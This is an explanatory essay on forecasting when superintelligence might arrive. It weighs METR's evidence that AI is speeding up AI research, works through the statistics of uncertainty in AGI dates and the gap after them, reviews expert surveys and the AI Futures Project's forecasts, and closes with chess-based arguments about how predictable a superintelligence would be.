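
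Tadepalli's next argument is about how much AI helps each researcher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said how much faster the newest model let them work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an average answer of around 12 times, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys for their small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no".

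Tadepalli and Cotra had nevertheless used the 12-times figure to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli had used a more cautious figure of 7 times in Greenblatt's model, which gave an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. He now thinks even 7 is implausible, because a company whose researchers were 7 times faster would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose its best AI models.

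The 98% figure assumes that a team's pace grows with the square root of its size, because larger teams duplicate work and spend more time coordinating. Making all researchers 7 times faster then has the same effect as making the team 49 times larger, so the company could dismiss 48 of every 49 researchers and keep its old pace. If they became 12 times faster, it could dismiss more than 99%. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade.

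When asked a version of this question, OpenAI's researchers said that having the newest models instead of GPT-5.2 was worth 40% of a team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. A team that lost 40% of its people would have to work 1/√0.6, or about 1.3, times as fast to keep up. The answer about computing power also implies about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, help on that scale makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

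He suggests two reasons why staff might give such high figures. First, people may remember the tasks on which AI helped most. For example, he wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, but that fivefold gain applied only to that job. Second, the form of the question may encourage large answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

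The comparison between the two companies is imperfect. OpenAI's question left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so 1.3 measures the gain over an older AI model rather than over no AI. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from their models than Anthropic's do from theirs. METR's estimate of a doubling came from test scores, so bad polls weaken the case that AI caused the doubling but don't show that the doubling didn't happen.

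Tadepalli's estimates of the AI effect (1.12) and the compute effect (1.24), however, multiply to only about 1.4. That is enough to explain the acceleration if it was 1.4, as it appears to be when the comparison includes other companies' models. If the true acceleration was 2, something else must have contributed another factor of about 1.4.

He also finds some support in Google DeepMind, which recently caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public tests with two models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon. Yet its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance were now deciding who leads, a company with less of it should have fallen behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Google DeepMind may have other advantages and outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models.

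On balance, METR's evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by more than a trivial amount. It doesn't establish the figure of 1.7, and a forecaster could defend using anything from 1.1 to 2.4.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's central objection would hold even if METR's figures were exactly right, because METR studied progress towards automating AI research and gathered no evidence about whether automated research leads to AI that excels at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

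A forecast of TED-AI by a given year can combine the chance that SAR arrives early enough with the chance that TED-AI then follows in time. Suppose two forecasters raise the first chance from 30% to 60% because of METR's report. One puts the second chance at 80% and the other at 10%.

| | Second step | TED-AI before the report | TED-AI after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 24% | 48% |
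| Second forecaster | 10% | 3% | 6% |

They agree about SAR, read the same evidence and respond to it in the same way, yet the difference between their forecasts grows from 21 percentage points to 42. More evidence about the automation of research would not bring their forecasts closer.

The reason to doubt the second step is that many fields outside AI research lack data and clear scores. A system learning to negotiate peace treaties, for example, has few cases to learn from, and each takes years. Faster AI research would not do much to speed up collecting such experience. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

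The reply is that removing AI systems' weaknesses is an AI researcher's job. If AI is bad at negotiation, that is a research problem, and SAR would by definition be at least as good as the best human researcher at solving it. It could look for methods that learn from fewer examples, build simulated negotiations, or find lessons in old diplomatic records that nobody has used for training. The AI Futures Model relies on this kind of reasoning when it treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research.

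Human experts provide some support for the reply. A senior diplomat may have learned the job from thirty years of work, a few dozen negotiations and a lot of reading. That much experience must be enough for a good enough learner, so an automated researcher would only have to discover how to build one. Thousands of copies could then share what each had learned. A sceptic can answer that the diplomat also grew up among other people, with a brain that evolution had shaped for dealing with them. The automated researcher would also need to tell whether a new method had made the AI a better negotiator, which is difficult when nobody can score a negotiation reliably.

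The reply is more convincing for TED-AI than for superintelligence. Human experts show that a career's worth of experience can produce a top expert, but no example shows that the same experience could produce a mind far better than any expert, however efficiently it learned. Once AI had learned everything useful from human records, it might have to make new discoveries by acting in the world, where the speed of real-world processes would limit its progress. Evidence that AI is automating AI research is therefore good evidence about SAR, weaker evidence about TED-AI and weaker still about superintelligence.

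Lifland and colleagues' methods reflect this. Their extrapolations of Anthropic's automation levels and of staff estimates predict only when SAR will arrive. For later milestones, they rely on the full AI Futures Model and a simple model by Tom Davidson. The AI Futures Model translates research skill into general ability in a way its authors call very rough, and Davidson's model assumes a software-driven explosion.

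Researchers could collect better evidence on the second step without waiting for SAR. They could measure how fast AI is improving at tasks a computer can check and at tasks only experienced people can judge, such as advising a failing hospital. If progress on both had doubled since October 2025, the reply would look much stronger. If progress had doubled only on the tasks a computer can check, the sceptics would have their best evidence yet. The index behind METR's estimate can't distinguish these cases, because it consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check.

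### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Another input to the feedback model is whether AI's contribution will keep growing by itself. In a September 2026 economic analysis, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for this to happen.

This can be true even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, because progress can be fast without still speeding up. AI might, for example, take over software research on a fixed number of computers and immediately double its pace. If r is 0.7, each further doubling of software efficiency takes about 35% longer than the last, and research is back at its old pace after a little more than two doublings. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and the pace keeps increasing. Someone measuring the speed of progress on the day of the takeover would get the same result in both cases.

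METR's findings are somewhat more worrying than that economic judgement. It saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and considered the risk of faster acceleration significant. METR had internal data that outside economists lack, but it repeatedly changed its mind about the bottlenecks. Anthropic removed the analysis of them from the public report, so readers can't compare the evidence for the two views.

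Later measurements should help, but the few available now are consistent with very different futures. Besides the speed-up of 1.7 in November, Lifland and colleagues tried a version of their forecast that assumed AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. Three simple ways of extrapolating these two numbers a year ahead give the following results.

| Assumption | Speed-up in May 2027 | Speed-up in November 2027 |
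|---|---|---|
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| It is multiplied by 1.42 every six months | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| The part above 1 is multiplied by 3.5 every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 |

The third assumption is only that AI's extra contribution keeps growing by the same factor, though this may look extreme. By May 2027, a good measurement could probably show whether it is correct. Distinguishing between the first two assumptions would take longer, because the difference between 2.2 and 2.4 is much smaller than METR's uncertainty range.

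### How the evidence compares with the evidence for AGI

Forecasters of AGI have years of public data on many companies' test scores, time horizons, computing power and revenue. Outsiders can also test released models and repeat the forecasters' calculations. The data are imperfect, but if a forecast of next year's scores is wrong, anyone can see the error and the forecaster can learn from it.

A public record of the loop itself has only just begun. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, and it plans to update the index regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February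 to 26% in August, and no work had reached full autonomy. Anthropic calculates the index from internal records, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. The index also measures only how much of the work AI does, and a company could automate much of its research without speeding up the part that limits progress.

To forecast the gap, a forecaster has about a year of apparent acceleration to go on, measured mainly at one company, with most of the best evidence removed. She has weaker grounds for choosing r than for choosing the growth rate in an AGI forecast, and fewer chances to discover a bad choice. Regular reports from several companies could narrow this difference within a few years, but they would still describe AI research done largely with human help. She would have to assume that the same relationships hold when people are no longer involved.

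## Comparing the uncertainty of the two dates

The date of superintelligence is often more uncertain than the date of AGI, but it doesn't have to be, even when a forecaster knows little about the gap between them. The date of superintelligence is the date of AGI plus the gap, and these two unknowns can partly cancel out if a later AGI tends to be followed by a shorter gap.

### Adding the gap to the date of AGI

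Statisticians usually measure the spread of a forecast by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far outcomes typically fall from the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a sum follows a simple rule:

Var(date of superintelligence) = Var(date of AGI) + Var(gap) + 2 × Cov(date of AGI, gap)

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive if the gap tends to be longer when AGI arrives later and negative if it tends to be shorter. It equals the correlation between the AGI date and the gap, a number from −1 to +1, multiplied by both standard deviations.

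Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is five years for the date of AGI and three years for the gap.

| Correlation | Variance of superintelligence's date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 + 9 = 34 | 5.8 years |
| +0.5 | 25 + 9 + 15 = 49 | 7.0 years |
| −0.5 | 25 + 9 − 15 = 19 | 4.4 years |

With a correlation of −0.5, she is surer about when superintelligence will arrive than about when AGI will. To see how this can happen in a simpler case, suppose AGI will arrive either in 2030, with superintelligence following six years later, or in 2036, with superintelligence following one year later. The two possible dates for AGI are six years apart, but those for superintelligence, 2036 and 2037, are only one year apart. If the early AGI had the short gap and the late AGI the long one, superintelligence would arrive in 2031 or 2042.

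The date of superintelligence is less uncertain than the date of AGI only when the correlation between the AGI date and the gap is below −σ(gap)/(2σ(AGI)), where σ is the standard deviation. Here that threshold is −3/10, or −0.3. If the gap's standard deviation were only one year, the threshold would be −0.1. So for someone who expects a short and fairly predictable gap, the superintelligence date is less uncertain even if late AGI has only a slight tendency to bring a short gap.

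The result changes when AGI is close. Suppose the forecaster's standard deviation for AGI's date has fallen to one year, while her standard deviation for the gap between AGI and superintelligence is still three years. If AGI's date and the gap are independent, the variance of superintelligence's date is 1 + 9 = 10, and the gap accounts for 90% of it, compared with 26% before. Her standard deviation for superintelligence has fallen from 5.8 years to 3.2, but it is now more than three times her standard deviation for AGI. AGI's date could be the more uncertain one only if its correlation with the gap were below −1.5, which is impossible. Superintelligence has the more uncertain date whenever the gap's standard deviation is more than twice AGI's, whatever the correlation.

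If a forecaster gives "never" any probability, her forecast has no finite variance, so she has to set "never" aside or use percentiles. But percentiles do not add up as variances do. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking 21, and the same is true, independently, of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Each median is one year, but the chance that both are short is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median for superintelligence is 22 years rather than the two years given by adding the medians. Most published forecasts have a long late tail, so adding a median gap to a median AGI date can give a badly wrong median for superintelligence.

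### Whether a late AGI means a long gap

Tom Davidson's figures from 2023 suggest a positive correlation. His median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms was 10^36 calculations. He also worked out what he would expect if the median were 10^31, a hundred thousand times less, which would bring AGI much closer. He defined "takeoff" as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

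| Length of takeoff | Probability if the median is 10^36 | Probability if the median is 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

Davidson thought that if AGI is very hard to build, the step from 20% of tasks to all of them is more likely to be hard too. He also expected some sources of progress to run out. Much recent progress has come from using a growing share of the world's chips to train AI, and that share can't grow forever. If AI takes a long time to reach 20%, companies may already have made the easy increases by then.

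His percentages describe the approach to AGI, so they apply to the gap between AGI and superintelligence only if the same causes operate before and after AGI. They do in the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025. In 17% of its simulations, better research taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. That share rose to 35% among the simulations in which AI could take over coding by 2027. One reason is that some inputs determine how much automation speeds up research both before and after AI can take over coding. Another is that the modellers assumed fast progress in coding would tend to go with fast progress in research taste, so the correlation is partly built into the model.

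A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that cases with longer timelines also have slower growth, which would broaden the late end of the forecast distribution.

Kokotajlo has doubts about the correlation, although he helped to build the model. In the AI Futures Project's account of the model, he suggests that if AGI comes late, takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. If the stock of computing power doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and a company that could have run 10,000 automated researchers could run 320,000. He adds that the first methods to reach AGI might use computing power very inefficiently, which would leave plenty of room to run the same system with much less.

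The two arguments depend on different reasons for the delay. If AGI is late because it needs far more computing power, the extra chips are not a surplus, since each automated researcher may need 32 times as many. If it is late because nobody has had some essential idea, chips accumulate and are ready to use when somebody does. A ban on large training runs that did not restrict chip production would similarly let chips accumulate.

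The sign of the correlation may therefore differ between early and late dates. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the most likely reason is that AI is already speeding up its own development, which would also tend to shorten the gap. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, a missing idea becomes a more plausible explanation than it is now, and Kokotajlo's argument becomes stronger. A single correlation for the whole forecast would hide this difference. Nobody has observed such a gap, so the evidence on both sides comes from models and reasoning. The sign matters less for someone who expects AGI soon, because most of the variance comes from the gap either way.

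### What surveys of researchers imply

Few surveys have asked about both AGI and the gap. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to answer questions about both in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They first asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches or beats an ordinary person at the work of most professions. This is close to AGI as defined here. They then asked people to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within 30 years.

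The median answers for the arrival of the first human-level AI were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median answers for the time from then to superintelligence were a 10% chance of less than two years and a 75% chance of less than 30 years.

These answers allow a rough comparison of the two uncertainties. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the 53 years between 2022 and 2075 correspond to a standard deviation of about 21 years for the date of AGI. For the gap between AGI and superintelligence, suppose the chance that superintelligence is still to come halves every 15 years. Superintelligence would then have a 75% chance of arriving within 30 years of AGI and a 9% chance of arriving within two, which is very close to the survey's answers. This distribution has a standard deviation of 15/0.693, or about 22 years. On these figures, the gap was about as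 uncertain as the date of AGI. If the two were independent, the standard deviation for the date of superintelligence would be about 30 years. That date would be less uncertain than the date of AGI only if the correlation between the AGI date and the gap were below about −0.5.

The table repeats the calculation for each group that Müller and Bostrom surveyed. The last three columns show standard deviations in years, and the final one assumes independence.

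| Group | 10th to 90th percentile for AGI | Chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of AGI | AGI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2022–2075 | 10%, 75% | 21 | 22 | 30 |
| People at conferences on AGI | 2022–2065 | 15%, 90% | 17 | 13 | 21 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 2023–2080 | 10%, 60% | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 2020–2093 | 5%, 55% | 28 | 38 | 47 |
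| The most cited AI authors | 2024–2070 | 5%, 50% | 18 | 43 | 47 |

The date of superintelligence is more uncertain than the date of AGI in every row. The gap between the two dates accounts for a little over a third of the variance in the superintelligence date for the people at the AGI conferences, and 85% for the most cited authors. For the most cited authors, the superintelligence date would be more uncertain whatever the correlation between the AGI date and the gap. The groups also disagreed much more about the gap than about the date of AGI. Their median dates for AGI were all between 2040 and 2050, while the chances they gave of superintelligence within 30 years of AGI ranged from 50% to 90%.

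The standard deviations are approximate. The medians combine answers from different people, so it's possible that no respondent held the combined view. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never", and 16.5% did so when asked when the chance of AGI would reach 90%. Counting those answers would widen the forecasts for both AGI and superintelligence. The sample was also far from random, since Müller and Bostrom had organised some of the conferences themselves and only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied.

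Other large collections of forecasts cover AGI in more depth than what follows it. Between 2022 and December 2024, the median date in AI Impacts' surveys for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2042, and the median date for when every occupation would be automated moved from 2164 to 2098. The forecast for the more distant milestone moved much further, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference, so this is weak evidence about superintelligence.

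Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates of the time until AGI have fallen from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even for definitions that require skill with robots. On Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026, the forecast date was August 2028 for the weaker form and October 2032 for the stronger. Neither date shows how long the forecasters expect the gap between the two forms to be.

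### From coding to superintelligence at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project often revises its forecasts for several milestones, so its figures show how the uncertainty about each date changes as AGI approaches. In December 2025 Lifland forecast when the Automated Coder, AI that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, his 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following within a year and a 60% chance of following within three.

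Most of Lifland's uncertainty about superintelligence therefore came from the first date. By the same rough conversion as before, his 57-year range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 years. Even if the gap's standard deviation were ten years, the total would rise only to about 25, so the date of superintelligence would be only about a tenth more uncertain.

His departures from the model also brought the two median dates about three years closer together. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He expected coding automation to arrive later than the model predicted because of unknown mistakes in the model. But he thought the model's takeoff was too slow, because it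 left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast in August 2026, made the same two kinds of adjustment more explicitly. He widened the forecast for the first milestone and limited how short or long the interval after it could be. Lifland and colleagues report that his results from the model were a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. In each simulation, he then set a maximum time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that a mathematical model might miss.

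By August 2026 the team had a simple way to estimate when coding would be automated. They took the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracted 1, and assumed that the remainder would grow exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the remainder was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the remainder 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

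Most of these guesses don't change the answer much. If full automation needed a factor of 32, as in the full model, it would arrive less than four months later. If the excess doubled every three and a half months, the wait would be 15 months instead of 21. Today's speed-up matters more, because starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would make the wait 44 months. But even a range of 15 to 44 months is narrow compared with the decades that a small error in r can add to the gap.

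He was struck that extrapolating revenue and extrapolating METR's time horizons both gave almost the same date as this method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs to all three methods, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic brought the dates closer still. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in several ways. Filtering the full model to match METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave the latest date, mid-2028. These dates fall within about a year and a half, which is some measure of how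 closely the methods agree, although several use data from the same company.

The team's members gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so even the most confident member gave a 35% chance that it would take longer. Superintelligence comes after TED-AI, so it cannot be more likely to arrive by then. A year earlier, most of the uncertainty was about when AI would automate coding. By November 2026, more of it was about what would follow, as expected from the formula when the first milestone is near.

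Since August, these forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A forecast of the actual date of superintelligence would also have to include the chance of a deliberate delay. If governments are more likely to act once they have seen AGI, that chance adds more uncertainty to the gap between AGI and superintelligence than to the date of AGI.

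### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the gap. According to Patel, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. In their conversation, Erdil said 10 to 20%.

Erdil said the main difference between them was how strongly each believed in an explosion driven by software alone, with something like ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in it. Kokotajlo thought that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away" fairly quickly then.

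Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but his forecast is spread over many years because it includes one group of outcomes in which AI surpasses every expert within about three years and another in which full automation takes well over a decade. Such a forecast is wide even if the forecaster is sure of the date within each group. Someone who gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2045 would have a standard deviation of 6.8 years, entirely from not knowing whether the explosion will happen.

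Published forecasts of the gap use different start and end points, so the next table also gives their definitions. One forecast in the table, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, starts with AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI surpasses the geniuses in every field, even if a different system does so in each.

| Forecast | Start | Finish | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
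| Müller and Bostrom, everyone surveyed | As good as a typical human in most professions | Far better than every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Replaces all the coders at an AI project | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 |

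The researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected a much longer gap than the two later forecasters did. In the last row, the middle half of the forecast for the gap runs from one to ten years. That range would add little uncertainty to the date of superintelligence if the AGI forecast covered half a century, but it would account for most of the uncertainty if the AGI forecast covered only two or three years.

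### Predictions of AGI since the 1970s

Like Good and Vinge, other early forecasters gave dates that have since passed. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce. Asked how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level, 1% chose ten years and 17% chose twenty. Both dates had passed by the early 1990s without such computers. Another 19% chose fifty years, or about 2022, and 25% chose longer. Whether the fifty-year group was nearly right depends on what counts as human-level intelligence.

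Three decades later, forecasts were much more pessimistic. At a conference in 2006 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Small polls at specialist conferences soon produced earlier dates. In 2009 the median answer was 2040 for AI passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. People at another conference in 2011 put human-level AI at 2050. The differences depend at least as much on who voted as on when.

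The AI Futures Project thinks that predicting AGI from the brain's computing power has "a surprisingly good track record". In 1988 Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040, with machines far surpassing people by 2050. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

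One of these forecast dates has passed without AGI, and several others are still in the future. The forecasts look good mainly because many people now expect AGI at about the same time, so their success so far is largely agreement with other forecasts. Kurzweil and Legg will have done remarkably well if AGI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2060, they will look stubborn for having kept to their dates.

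Forecasts from more elaborate models have also changed. Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI when he built it, but gave the late 2020s or early 2030s after an update with newer figures for computing power and algorithms.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, which here means roughly TED-AI. It includes the original statement for most of the forecasts, but the project reconstructed some of the early figures from predictions about related events. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

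| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

A forecaster can revise her dates even if her forecasting is sound. Suppose she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, with a median ten years away. If a year passes without AGI or other news, her median is still ten years away, so the date moves a year later. Kokotajlo's record between December 2022 and January 2026 looks much like this. His median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, but it was about four and a half years away at the beginning and about five at the end.

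Lifland's early revisions are harder to explain this way. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, each to an earlier date. A forecaster who can predict that next year's evidence will make her date earlier should move it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that she is reacting too slowly. The run could also be bad luck, especially if a single surprise, such as how well large language models worked, led to several of the revisions.

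Agreement between methods calls for the same caution. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues take this as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. But the people who use these methods see the same new AI systems and read each other's forecasts, so the methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest.

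In 2025 and 2026 the revisions were fast and went in both directions. In April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had just moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. The scenario kept its 2027 date because he still considered that the single most likely year. In August 2026, as a reader noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, his estimate of the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. By November the lowest estimate anyone on the team gave was 35%.

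Revisions to forecasts of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence have depended less on evidence. In the takeoff model that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. By December, each doubling in the median case took 20% longer than the last when AI improved only in research taste. If nothing else contributed and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about three years under the April assumption and 26 under the December one. The full model also accounts for growing computing power and better coding, so its forecasts differ by much less. The change came from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, rather than from observing AI improve itself.

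By contrast, when new coding measurements led Kokotajlo to move his median for the Automated Coder in April 2026, he moved his median for TED-AI by about the same amount, a year and a half. He changed his estimate of when the gap between them would begin but barely changed his estimate of its length. A forecaster who keeps receiving evidence of this kind will narrow her forecast for AGI but not her forecast for the gap.

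### Testing forecasts before the event

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A weather forecaster can check their calibration within a few months, because each day resolves one forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to judge calibration by. Even when AGI arrives, each forecaster will have only one result to check. A forecaster whose 10th percentile was 2026 and 90th was 2060 will not have been clearly wrong if AGI arrives in 2027, 2045 or even 2065.

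Waiting provides only a little evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 3%. If five years pass without AGI, the first had given that outcome a 59% chance (0.9^5) and the second an 86% chance (0.97^5). A judge who began with no preference between them should now be about 59% confident in the second. Waiting can show that a date was too early, as it did with Moravec's, but nobody can show that a date was too late until AGI exists.

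Results that come before AGI can reveal both kinds of error. In 2022, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The Project also grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70 to 90%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that one prediction was clearly wrong by then: that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a high priority. In November METR's figures, if correct, put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

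Twenty correct predictions about AI tests are much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than twenty correct daily weather forecasts. The same few AI systems produce most of the test results, so one unexpectedly good system can make all twenty predictions wrong at once. The scenario's predictions graded so far all cover the period before its intelligence explosion, so they don't test its account of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

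No one can begin checking forecasts of the gap until AGI arrives and people agree that it has. If it arrives in 2040, the median date Müller and Bostrom reported, their respondents' two-year forecasts can be checked in 2042. If superintelligence hasn't appeared by then, checking the 30-year forecasts could take until 2070.

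## Predicting what a superintelligence could do

Forecasting what a superintelligence could do is a separate problem from forecasting when it will arrive. Vinge offered almost no answer to it, because he thought lesser minds could not foresee what greater ones would do. He was largely right about a superintelligence's individual actions, but less so about their results, which can be easier to predict for a very capable mind than for one that only equals our own.

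### Why a weaker player cannot foresee the moves

Vinge first encountered the problem as a fiction writer, when he tried to write a story about an amplified human mind. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, quotes Vinge's account.

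In his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. We can at least ask what a capable person would do with that much time. A "strongly" superhuman mind would also think better. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Forecasts of large numbers of fast, expert-level AIs are therefore easier to justify than forecasts of minds that understand things no human can.

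The usual argument for unpredictability comes from chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction:

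1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The third step does not always hold. If speed is part of intelligence, someone who needed ten years to work out what the machine would decide in a second would not be its equal. A person could also predict a decision because the machine had announced it. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, a child can know the best move as well as any superintelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* accepts this last exception.

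The proof makes it very unlikely that an unaided person could predict everything a superintelligence did across many difficult areas. Yampolskiy claims little more than this. He says that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", but accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. The full title of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* also refers to predicting "all actions".

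### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess also shows why unpredictable moves need not make the result unpredictable. The Elo formula turns the difference between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's rating advantage. A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0.

| Rating advantage | Stronger player's expected score per game | Weaker player's expected points from 100 games |
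|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The moves remain unpredictable at every level. A spectator with a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's next 40 moves would get all 40 right about once in a trillion games. Yet she can be almost certain who will win, especially over a series. In an 11-game match without draws, a player with a 400-point rating advantage would win the match about 99.98% of the time.

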